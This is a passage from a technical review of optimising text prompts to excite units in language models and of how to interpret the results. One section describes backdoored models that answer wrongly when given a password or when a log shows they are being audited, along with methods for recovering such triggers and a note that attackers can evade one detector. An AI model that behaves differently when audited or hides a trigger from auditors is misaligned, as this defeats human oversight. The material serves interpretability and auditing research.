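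A second failure involved neurons that respond to one particular token. The word "for" strongly excited one such neuron, but none of the words closest to "for" in embedding space were among the 30 that excited it most. Gradient ascent has no useful gradient to follow towards such a token until it is almost there.

Bäuerle and Wexler had more success when they optimised the input to reproduce a whole layer's activations for a known sentence. The optimiser recovered much of the sentence, more easily from early layers than from late ones, and some of its mistakes were near-synonyms, such as "venues" for "sites". Like the groups of 250 neurons, this target restricts the input much more than a single neuron does. A method that fails to excite one neuron can therefore still work as an optimiser, which makes it harder to blame the failure on discrete input alone.

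### Swapping one token at a time

The next family of methods keeps a real text at every step and changes it by swapping tokens. *BayesPrompt* credits the idea to Ebrahimi and colleagues (2018). Their method, HotFlip, uses the gradient with respect to the one-hot input to estimate the effect of every possible swap, then makes the swap with the best estimate.

In the toy example, the gradient at A is (0.2, 1), so the estimated activation after a swap is the current 0.2 plus 0.2 times the change in $x$ plus 1 times the change in $y$:

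| Swap | Estimated activation | True activation | Distance from A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 0.2 − 0.16 + 1.3 = 1.34 | 0.30 | 1.53 |
| A to C | 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.7 = 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.73 |

HotFlip would choose B, which is much worse than C. Its estimate leaves out the product of the two changes, which is −1.04 for B and 0.14 for C. This product would be negligible for a small step on a pixel, but for a swap it can be larger than the other terms.

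There are two ways to limit the effect of these errors. One is to treat the estimates as a shortlist and run the model on several candidates, which in the toy example would show that C is better. The other is to consider only tokens close to the current one, where the estimate is more accurate. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, use the second method to search for glitch tokens, which a model cannot reliably repeat. They look for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, estimate this uncertainty for the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token and test the best 8.

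On average, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that their method proposed were glitch tokens, 10.5% more than with the best earlier detector. The earlier detectors relied on patterns in the embeddings and used no gradient search, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from staying close. Staying close also has a drawback, as with the BERT neuron that responded to "for", because nothing about the neighbouring tokens indicated that "for" would excite it.

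Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 in research on attacks against chatbots, takes the first route. To excite a unit, it repeats the following steps:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once, and estimate the effect of putting every vocabulary token at every position.
2. Keep a shortlist of the best-ranked replacements, for example the top 512.
3. Make a batch of new prompts, each with one token replaced at random from the shortlist.
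4. Run the model on the whole batch and continue with the prompt that excites the unit most.

Every prompt that GCG evaluates is made of real tokens, so no activation is lost at the end, but it is unclear how much its shortlist helps. Cardoso and colleagues tested this for 50 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. They took prompts saved from earlier GCG runs and made 64 swaps using tokens from the top 1,024 of the gradient's ranking, and another 64 using tokens to which the language model gave high probability at that position.

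The swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, so a token ranked 900th was about as likely to help as one ranked 10th. However, the largest gains clustered near the top, so trying the best-ranked tokens occasionally raises the activation a lot.

However, all these ranks are in the top 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, the gradient ranked more of the helpful ones highly. The gradient seems useful for narrowing the vocabulary to a shortlist, but poor at choosing among the tokens on it. It also ranked some of the helpful tokens that the language model proposed near the bottom, so GCG would never have tried them. Most of these were punctuation or formatting.

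### Adding fluency to the objective

GCG usually returns a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and different scripts, because nothing in its objective favours ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues therefore added a penalty for improbable text in their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, EPO maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} H(m(t_{\leq i}), t_{i+1})$$

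Here $f(t)$ is the unit's activation and $m(t_{\leq i})$ is the language model's prediction after reading the first $i$ tokens. The term $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts relative to activation.

EPO found two prompts for a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, and the weight $\lambda$ on cross-entropy determines which one scores higher. "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" has an activation of 3.03 and a mean cross-entropy of about 4.5. "UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA" has a higher activation, 3.54, but a cross-entropy of about 8.2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first scores about 2.58 and the second 2.72, so the less fluent prompt ranks higher. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are about −1.5 and −4.6, which reverses the order.

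The right weight depends on the unit and on how readable the result has to be, so Thompson and colleagues use eight weights between 0.1 and 10 instead of choosing one in advance. They keep a population of eight prompts. In each round, EPO makes 32 variants of every prompt, using swaps like those of GCG, and runs the model on all 256 variants. For each weight, it keeps the variant with the highest score. The same variant may be kept for several weights, and forbidding this made the results much worse.

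The output is an approximate Pareto frontier, a set of prompts in which no prompt is both less fluent than another and excites the unit less. GCG is the special case with one prompt and a fluency weight of zero.

EPO's fluency term serves much the same purpose as the blur penalties and jitter that image researchers add. Some text targets need further constraints. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the model predict "dog", the optimiser often repeated "dog". They then rejected every prompt that contained the word, and one of the prompts they found after that began with "canine".

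To include directions not chosen for being interpretable, they also tested EPO on 50 random directions in each of seven layers. They compared it with 1,024 random prompts and with a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. EPO reached the highest values overall. But when they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper end of the range for 12-token passages of the Pile, the scan did slightly better. So, at least for random directions, EPO's advantage over real text came from prompts unlike most real text. Researchers disagree about how informative such prompts are.

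### Beam search and ADAPT

A search can also work without the gradient. Beam search starts with short prompts, uses the language model to pick several likely next tokens for each one, keeps the extended prompts that excite the unit most and repeats. Cardoso and colleagues tested a beam search called BEAST, which tries 32 continuations of each of 128 prompts at every step. One forward pass gives both the unit's activation and the next-token probabilities, so the search needs no backward pass.

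Beam search only adds tokens at the end, so it can get stuck when the target is the activation at the last position. For a latent that responds only to the made-up word "foo", the search will tend to produce "foo foo foo", because any other token at the end switches the latent off. A better prompt might have one "foo" at the end and a more suitable context before it, but the search can't go back and write that context.

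Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, combines the two approaches. It begins with a beam search that can also insert tokens in the middle of the prompt. It then improves the resulting prompts over 25 rounds. Each round uses either GCG's swaps or swaps drawn from the language model's predictions, with equal probability. The predicted swaps can introduce punctuation marks and other tokens that the gradient undervalues.

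ADAPT also divides its prompts into three groups, and a strong prompt in one group can't replace those in another. Without this separation, the whole population may soon consist of slight variations on a single prompt. ADAPT's fluency penalty is weak at the start and increases in later rounds.

Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 SAE latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, counting only activation. Each entry gives the share of latents on which the method in the row beat the method in the column:

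| | GCG | EPO | BEAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| GCG | | 63.2% | 56.4% |
| EPO | | | 49.8% |

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two often failed on different latents, which supports combining them. GCG succeeded where ADAPT failed on only a few latents, and people found ADAPT's prompts easier to interpret. The comparison covers one small model and one family of SAEs, with settings chosen for the paper that introduced ADAPT, so the exact margins may not carry over to other setups.

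### Why GCG beats EPO in one benchmark and loses in another

EPO lost to GCG on most latents in that comparison, but in *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) it beat GCG on 92.4% of latents. It also beat the strongest corpus examples on 95.1% of latents, and on 97.3% it beat prompts that GPT-4o wrote after seeing those examples and a description of the latent. The benchmark contains 205 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though these win rates appear to cover only the 102 from Gemma.

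The comparisons used different rules. Graham and colleagues counted only texts with a mean cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. Texts below this range often repeat one word, and texts above it are often gibberish. Of EPO's 838 outputs, 754 were in this range, compared with 124 of GCG's 306. For 22 latents, GCG had no eligible text. Cardoso and colleagues didn't filter texts this way, so GCG could win their comparison with gibberish.

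The filter does not fully explain the difference between EPO and GCG. Without it, EPO's outputs in the same benchmark still had a higher average activation, at 3.33 times the corpus maximum compared with 2.18 for GCG, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. When the filter was kept but the target was the unit's average activation over the whole text, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents.

The two studies also set up the searches differently:

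| | Cardoso and colleagues | Graham and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG's prompts | Six independent ones | One for each of three starting texts |
| EPO's prompts | One population of six | A population of eight for each of three starting texts |
| Prompt length | 10 tokens for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO | 36 tokens |
| Rounds | 50 | 150 for each starting text |
| Layers of Gemma 2 2B | 3 to 25 | 15 and above |
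| Texts that count | All | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 |
| GCG beats EPO | 63.2% | 6.3% |

Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG and EPO the same number of prompts, candidates and rounds, but they point out that their version of GCG reports the best of six searches, while EPO's six prompts soon become variations on one another. This makes EPO close to a single GCG search that uses the rest of its computation to improve fluency. Graham and colleagues ran GCG as EPO with a population of one, which left it with far fewer candidates. They also chose latents from the later layers, where GCG tends to do worse. A fair test would run both methods on the same latents, with the same number of model runs and independent searches, and report the results with and without the filter. Until someone does this, the two studies are compatible, and neither shows that one method is the better optimiser.

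### Where searches get stuck

All the swapping methods are prone to getting stuck at local optima, which are prompts that no single swap improves even though much better prompts exist. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the neuron that responds to phrases like "for example", with a different random start each time. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. Someone who had run EPO only once might have concluded that the neuron responds weakly to everything.

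The starting text explains only part of this. On 50 mostly difficult latents, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts. Even from the same prompt, the best and worst results typically differed by 20% of the highest activation in the dataset. Starting from text the language model had generated gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

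Two-token words are a simple example of a trap. If the best prompt contains such a word, changing either token alone produces a nonsense fragment, which lowers the fluency and may not excite the unit. Only changing both tokens at once would help, and neither GCG nor the basic EPO does that. Gradient steps on an image avoid this trap because they change every pixel at once.

Latents that respond to only a few tokens are hard to excite for a related reason. Most token swaps give no information about where the right token is, so Cardoso and colleagues compare the task to finding a needle in a haystack. In the benchmark of Graham and colleagues, EPO did better on latents that respond to many different words than on those that respond to one or two.

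The remedies are mostly larger jumps and more starting points. Every 30 rounds, Thompson and colleagues discard all but one of EPO's prompts and regrow the population from the one that remains. Within 10 rounds of doing so, the results are typically better than before at every level of fluency. Thompson and colleagues also suggest averaging the gradient over several neighbouring prompts to make the estimates more reliable.

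Graham and colleagues built two versions of EPO that can change many tokens at once. In the first, GPT-4o reads the current prompts every 50 rounds and writes similar new ones. In the second, a language model designed to fill gaps in a text rewrites the prompts every 15 rounds, keeping only the quarter of tokens that contribute most to the activation and a random selection of the others. The first version beat ordinary EPO on 57% of latents and the second on 60%, though the first result is uncertain enough to be consistent with no improvement. Both versions still get stuck.

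### What a search costs

Each search result depends on luck, so a careful user has to run several searches for every unit. An EPO run on Pythia-12B took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one GPU. Graham and colleagues needed about 1.05 seconds per round on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, so 150 rounds from each of three starting texts take roughly 8 minutes per latent. Cardoso and colleagues' runs took about 80 seconds each under good conditions.

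These times are acceptable for a few units but too long for a whole dictionary. The SAEs in Cardoso and colleagues' benchmark have about 16,000 latents per layer. At 80 seconds per latent, searching a single layer would occupy one processor for about 15 days.

One pass over a dataset records the activations of every unit, whereas EPO needs a separate run for each unit. An EPO run with the settings of Thompson and colleagues tests 300 × 256 = 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens, or about 0.9 million tokens. For their study of single neurons, they scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile, as much text as about 540 EPO runs process. EPO also has to compute gradients, so the two methods take equal compute at somewhat fewer than 540 units, and the scan takes less when there are more units than that.

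Synthesis is more attractive when the target is a combination that a dataset rarely contains. Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to search for a prompt that excites two latents at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, with an objective that rewards exciting both over exciting only one. The resulting prompt contains "Stark magnet", which combines a Marvel hero's surname with the second topic. But no prompt can fully activate two latents at the same position if each responds to a different single token.

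## Judging what an optimised prompt shows

A search returns a prompt and its activation, but doesn't explain why the prompt activates the unit. The prompt may reveal a feature, meaning that it contains something that also activates the unit in ordinary text. Or it may exploit the network, working only through a combination of tokens that the model never encounters in normal use, which makes it poor evidence of what the unit usually does. Whether a person can read the prompt is not a reliable way to tell which of these is happening.

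### The "example" neuron

Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, or L10.N5, is the one on which Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times. Many of the resulting prompts end in an ordinary phrase such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg" or the Spanish "ejemplo". Some contain misspellings, including "exmaple". Others stack several phrases, as in "ie for example". The table shows how some of the prompts end:

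| End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "so for example", after a fairly fluent text | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "so for example", after a garbled text | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| "ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |

The misspellings are useful because they suggest that the neuron responds to the word in many forms rather than to one particular token. People do type "exmaple", but someone relying on dataset examples would have to scan a great deal of text to find it.

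The stacked phrases are harder to interpret. Thompson and colleagues describe them as adversarial attacks, and infer that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more strongly when more of them are present. That may be right, but the printed prompts don't establish it. "So for example" activates the neuron more than "ie example, if" at about the same fluency. The words before the phrase also matter, since the same ending gives 7.34 in one prompt and 10.13 in another. Three of the 14 prompts contain "percent" or "percentage", so the neuron may respond partly to text about quantities. A proper test would keep the context fixed and change only the phrase.

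Thompson and colleagues also compared the prompts with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most in their scan of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimised prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the passages. So the prompts keep some of their advantage over real text even when they are about as fluent.

The label "example neuron" fits only the neuron's highest activations. Above an activation of 5, nearly every prompt contains a phrase related to examples. Below 5, many other kinds of prompt excite the neuron, and a search for the maximum misses them. For another neuron, in layer 3, even the strongest prompts have no clear theme. They contain words for components such as "nodal" and "subsystem", numbered-list markers such as "1:", and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what this neuron does, although EPO found prompts that excited it more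 than any passage in the dataset did.

### What optimised prompts contain

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied optimised prompts in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories with whole words as tokens, so that word fragments would not obscure the results. For each natural prompt, they used GCG to find another prompt that makes the model produce nearly the same continuations. They measured the remaining difference by the KL divergence, which is zero when two prompts give identical output probabilities. They optimised prompts for an output rather than an internal unit, so the findings apply to feature visualization only by analogy.

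Melamed and colleagues found that, for the two models whose training text they could inspect, the optimised prompts used rarer tokens than the natural ones and were spread more evenly over the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means every token appears equally often, the optimised prompts for the story model scored 0.90 and the natural prompts 0.71. They suggest that the model has had little training on rare tokens, so these tokens may give the search a stronger signal. If so, a rare token can end up in a prompt because its embedding is unusual rather than because its meaning fits.

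Removing the tokens of each prompt one at a time showed that a single token, often the final punctuation mark, usually had far more influence than the others. In the natural prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", removing the full stop changed the output by a KL divergence of 14.8, and removing "Tom" changed it by 7.7. In the optimised counterpart, removing the full stop changed the output by 16.2, and removing the next most influential token, "Bee", changed it by 2.8. Since natural prompts also depend heavily on one token, this dependence is not a sign of an exploit.

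In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied what the remaining tokens do. They collected 208 optimised ten-token prompts, each of which makes Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation word for word. They then deleted tokens for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. The search has to fill a fixed number of positions, so some tokens are probably only padding. They could almost never remove the last token, which usually led into the continuation much as it would in ordinary text.

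They next replaced each surviving token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 303, and the median was 15. Tokens with many substitutes act as fillers, which have to be present but could be almost anything. Tokens with few substitutes carry specific content, and their substitutes tend to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

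People can partly recognise the tokens with specific content. The four researchers marked the tokens that seemed important to them, and these had a median of 2 substitutes, against 15 for the rest. But the researchers could see the continuation while marking them, so they were explaining a known result rather than predicting it.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding about fillers. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "evil twin" for an unreadable prompt that works like a natural one. Replacing a token with the placeholder for unknown words generally changed the output more in the evil twins than in the natural prompts, although the researchers had expected many of the garbled tokens to be irrelevant.

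The difference probably comes from the tests. The placeholder is itself a strange input and may cause some of the damage, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of ordinary tokens. They also counted a replacement as harmless if the model still wrote the same words, while in the 2023 experiment any shift in the output probabilities counted as an effect. Trying only one replacement is therefore a weak test of whether a token matters.

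Evil twins also work on models other than the one that produced them. Melamed and colleagues took 100 twins optimised on the open model Vicuna and tried them on 14 models. On all but one, GPT-4 gave more than half of the responses the top rating for answering the original prompt. This suggests that the prompts don't rely only on accidents in one model's weights. However, the search started from readable prompts suggested by GPT-4, and recognisable words often survived. The twin of "Describe the star formation process", for example, still contains "of stars".

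### How the network processes them

Optimised and natural prompts can produce the same output through different internal activations. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) tested two OPT models with prompts that retrieve facts, such as which continent a place is on. They compared three types of prompt: text written by people, optimised tokens and freely optimised embeddings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated feed-forward neurons was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types.

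The neurons typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words. Those typical of optimised prompts tended to respond to programming terms, fragments and unusual characters, although in the larger model they also responded to many ordinary words. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that the models had developed a separate pathway for unnatural language as a side effect of training. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) likewise reports that gibberish prompts form their own clusters among a model's internal representations, but that the prompts also contain meaningful tokens, such as "wiki" in prompts for Wikipedia text.

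If optimised prompts went through a wholly separate pathway, feature visualization would be less useful, because the prompts would reveal little about how the network handles ordinary text. Melamed and colleagues tested this more directly in their 2025 experiments. For each layer, they ranked the dimensions of the last token's activations by how much their average differed between optimised and natural prompts. They then trained a simple classifier, called a sparse probe, on only the top few dimensions, and it separated the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy. Similar probes did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from random ones, which suggests that the first probes detected something more specific than disorder.

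They next set the distinguishing dimensions to zero and measured how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. They expected the predictions to change more for the optimised prompts, since these are also more sensitive to changes in their tokens. In most layers, the predictions changed about equally for both kinds of prompt, and more than when the researchers zeroed random dimensions.

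The dimensions that identify a prompt as optimised are therefore ones the model also relies on for ordinary text. This is evidence against optimised prompts using a wholly separate pathway, but it doesn't prove that the model processes both kinds of prompt in the same way, because zeroing a dimension that many computations use can disrupt two different computations equally.

Melamed and colleagues also converted each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token and compared the predictions for natural prompts with those for the matching optimised prompts. In models trained to follow instructions, the two were similar in the early layers, less similar in the middle and much more similar again in the last few. (In GoogLeNet, by contrast, synthetic images and photographs differed from the earliest layers on.) In language models without instruction training, the predictions tended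 to differ from the start. So a prompt that reproduces an output may not reproduce the middle-layer activations that normally lead to it, and anyone studying a middle-layer unit should measure it directly.

### Whether fluent prompts reveal more

Researchers disagree about whether a fluency penalty like EPO's makes prompts more informative. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in deployment, reveal more about the underlying mechanism and represent patterns that generalise better. Cardoso and colleagues doubt that the penalty helps explain a unit. They point out that attackers need fluent prompts to get past filters that block improbable text, but prompts for feature visualisation don't have to pass such filters.

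Cardoso and colleagues tested two possible benefits of a penalty. One was that it might steer the search away from poor local optima. They added penalties of four strengths to GCG and ran it on 50 mostly difficult latents. Stronger penalties led to lower activations across the whole set.

The other possible benefit was readability. Three raters, including one of the study's authors, scored prompts for those 50 latents and for 10 others for which prompts had exceeded the highest activation in the dataset. For each latent, they saw one prompt from plain GCG, one from GCG with a fluency weight of 1 and one from ADAPT, in random order. They scored each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples).

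The penalty made no significant difference to the scores. For plain GCG, activation relative to the dataset maximum predicted readability fairly well, with a correlation of 0.645, or about 42% of the variation in the scores. Almost all prompts that exceeded the dataset maximum were readable, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those of the other two methods. This doesn't settle whether fluency helps, because ADAPT applies its own penalty late in the search and differs from GCG in several other respects.

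Graham and colleagues also used human raters, but to answer a different question:

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people rated | How natural a sentence sounds | How clearly a prompt shows a latent's pattern |
| Raters | 5 | 3 |
| Material | 80 sentences edited to change a story's next word | 3 prompts for each of 60 latents |
| Main result | Ratings closely follow cross-entropy (rank correlation 0.94) | No significant gain from a fluency penalty |

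The first study shows that cross-entropy is a good measure of fluency, but not that fluent prompts explain a unit better. The evidence for the second claim is a few individual cases. For one latent, the dataset examples suggested recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants excited it more with famous people from the past. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1", and its published description misled GPT-4o, while the EPO methods found suitable prompts. These cases show that a search can correct a description, but they don't compare fluent prompts with equally strong prompts that are not fluent.

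The second study has a different weakness, because its raters already knew what each latent was supposed to respond to. They saw the researchers' explanation of each latent together with dataset examples. Someone who knows that a latent responds to magnets will notice "magnet" in a jumble of fragments, but someone without that knowledge may not be able to tell which fragment matters. Fluency would be most likely to help in the second case. The scale also gives its top score only to prompts that match the dataset examples, so a prompt that revealed something new about the latent would score lower.

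A correlation would appear even if raising the activation for a given latent didn't make its prompt clearer, because some latents have a simple pattern that is both easy to excite and easy to recognise. Adding ten latents with especially high activations probably also strengthened the observed correlation by widening the range of activations.

On present evidence, a fluency penalty does not help people recognise a pattern they already know. We do not yet know whether it helps them discover a new one. Researchers could find out by showing people only the prompts, asking them to describe the unit and testing their descriptions on new text.

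### Shortcuts to an output

Some prompts achieve their target in a way the researcher did not intend. In one of Graham and colleagues' tasks, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan and economists find it either "rash" or "sound". The optimiser could rewrite one sentence of the story to make "rash" more likely. EPO wrote a nearly meaningless sentence containing "shingles" and "fever headache", which primed the model for the medical sense of "rash".

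"Rash" is more likely after talk of shingles, so the model is working correctly. The problem is the target, which specified a word when the researchers had a meaning in mind. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO used a second meaning only once. EPO and GCG each took a cruder shortcut in 8 of the 20, writing the target word itself into the sentence. The version of EPO that has GPT-4o rewrite its prompts did so in 2. Banning the target word from the prompt prevents this, and Thompson and colleagues did so with "dog".

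Fluency does little to prevent shortcuts in optimised prompts. EPO added "however" to a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, which left the sentence in nearly normal English but changed the likely description of the house from "secure" to "vulnerable".

Cardoso and colleagues argue that such detours are mainly a problem when the target is an output, because many mechanisms can produce the same output. Choosing a latent as the target specifies where in the network the effect has to occur. This probably helps somewhat, but several earlier circuits may feed the same latent. Thompson and colleagues would like searches to look deliberately for prompts that activate a unit through different mechanisms.

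A shortcut can also be informative. Graham and colleagues note that if a latent that supposedly represents a concept responds to a word pattern instead, the shortcut has exposed a property of the latent.

### Recovering planted triggers

Researchers rarely know the correct answer when they judge an optimised prompt, but backdoored models are an exception. Researchers train these models to behave unusually only when the input contains a particular trigger, and can then compare the prompts a search finds with that trigger.

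Graham and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions incorrectly when the input contained a password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". EPO searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. It found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases, and GCG found it in 2.5%. Neither ever found the two-token or three-token password. The behaviour appears only once the whole password is present, so a search that changes one token at a time gets no signal from a partial match.

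Some prompts elicited a backdoored model's behaviour without the password that triggers it. One put a new question before the real one, which caused the model to answer wrongly. Another was an instruction to name the letters of the alphabet. A third, which began "Japanese women embody and project strength and", led to wrong answers for no apparent reason. An auditor who didn't know the password could easily mistake any of these prompts for it.

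Changing the target made a large difference in another model, a version of Gemma 2 9B that gave wrong answers when a system log indicated that someone was auditing it. EPO never produced a convincing audit log when the target was the wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe on examples of the trigger to find a direction in activation space that indicates its presence. When EPO maximised activation along this direction, its prompts came much closer to the real trigger and elicited the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

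EPO searched over discrete tokens both times, so discreteness alone cannot explain the earlier failure. The probe rewarded partial progress towards the trigger, while the final answer apparently did not. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have. Eliciting the behaviour is also easier than recovering the trigger's exact words.

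Newer search methods can recover longer triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested a method called CSO on models with the planted trigger "Tell me seriously". Depending on the model and dataset, CSO recovered this three-token phrase in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, compared with 7 to 19 for a baseline. *CSO-LLM* (2026) found a similarly large advantage for the same phrase in other models. These backdoors differ from the passwords, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

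Auditors can find some triggers without a search. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights without running it. The token that ranked highest on this statistic belonged to the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. An attacker who knew about the method could reduce the success rate to 0 of 16.

A planted trigger may also bypass the unit an investigator would choose to target. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English well into the later layers, because the trigger's signal was orthogonal to the direction that normally represents language. A search for text that activates a middle-layer unit for French would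 therefore probably miss the phrase.

### A checking procedure

The following steps test whether an optimised prompt reveals a feature. They require only running the model on new text and reading the unit's activation.

1. Run the search from several starting texts, and note each prompt's activation, its cross-entropy and the highest activation in a dataset. A pattern that recurs across independent runs is less likely to be an accident of one search.
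2. Delete tokens one at a time for as long as the activation stays close to its original value. This removes padding.
3. Replace each remaining token with many others, including related words, misspellings and unrelated words. If only related words work, the token's meaning probably matters. If almost anything works, the token is a filler.
4. Put the important tokens into ordinary sentences, and compare these with sentences that differ only in those tokens. For L10.N5, this means testing "for example", "ie for example" and a neutral phrase after the same opening words.
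5. Collect texts that excite the unit moderately as well as strongly. L10.N5 would pass the first four steps as an "example" neuron, and only this step would show its other responses.
6. If the target was an output, ban the target word and look for second meanings, changes of task and added questions. Then check whether the unit or behaviour of interest is active, and not just the output.

If the effect also appears in ordinary sentences, the optimised prompt shows something that activates the unit in normal use. Otherwise, the prompt may still expose a weakness that an attacker could use, but it doesn't show what the unit normally responds to.

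## Collecting the examples that excite a unit

A dataset search returns only real images or text, so its results could occur in normal use. But the examples it finds usually share several properties, and the unit may respond to only one of them. This problem is worse for text because of how corpora are put together and how long passages take to read.

### The procedure

Studies of language models vary in the details, but a careful search has six steps:

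1. Run the model over a corpus and record every unit's activation at every token.
2. Rank the passages by their highest activation and remove duplicates. Otherwise, one licence notice copied across many web pages could fill the whole top ten.
3. Add passages from lower in the range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top passages and five from each quarter of the unit's nonzero activations.
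4. Cut each passage to a short window and mark the active token. The same study keeps up to 32 tokens before it.
5. Write a short description of what the passages share. A person can do this, or a language model. The prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) asks for one concise description and forbids lists of possible interpretations, which seems likely to hide a second meaning if the unit has one.
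6. Test the description on new text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles, with up to 50 passages that activate the unit, 50 random ones that don't, and up to 50 harder ones that activate only a similar unit.

The third step matters for units like L10.N5, the "example" neuron, whose label fits only its highest activations.

### Photographs against synthetic images

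Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people can predict the response of a GoogLeNet channel from each kind of picture. Participants saw nine images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The reference images were photographs in some trials and synthetic images made with the 2017 method in others.

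The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap widened to 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs, and experts did no better than lay people.

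These figures are close to the best that people can do, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. Photographs may also have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in the design. They replaced the strongly exciting reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out whatever resembled the least exciting images. But elimination can't explain all of the photographs' advantage, because photographs still led by 73% to about 65% when Borowski and colleagues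 showed a single strongly exciting image and no weak ones.

The argument for synthetic images was that they isolate the cause of an activation, while a photograph of a dog's eye also contains the rest of the dog. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit, made two copies, and covered a different 90-by-90-pixel square in each. The 323 participants had to say which copy excited the unit more.

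People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 66% to 68% of the time with them, whether the references were synthetic images, photographs, a mix of both, or photographs blurred except for one patch. So synthetic images had no clear advantage on the task that should have suited them best, and photographs no longer had one either.

### The BERT illusion

In text, a clear pattern among a unit's top examples can come from the corpus rather than the unit. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that excited it most were about what a song means. In a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat.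 Someone who had seen only one of these lists would probably have felt sure of the label they gave the neuron.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora, including a random sample of Wikipedia, through BERT. They recorded activations at the special position that BERT adds to represent a whole sentence. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any property that several of the sentences shared. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it held the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or ten sentences drawn at random.

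| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences that fit the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
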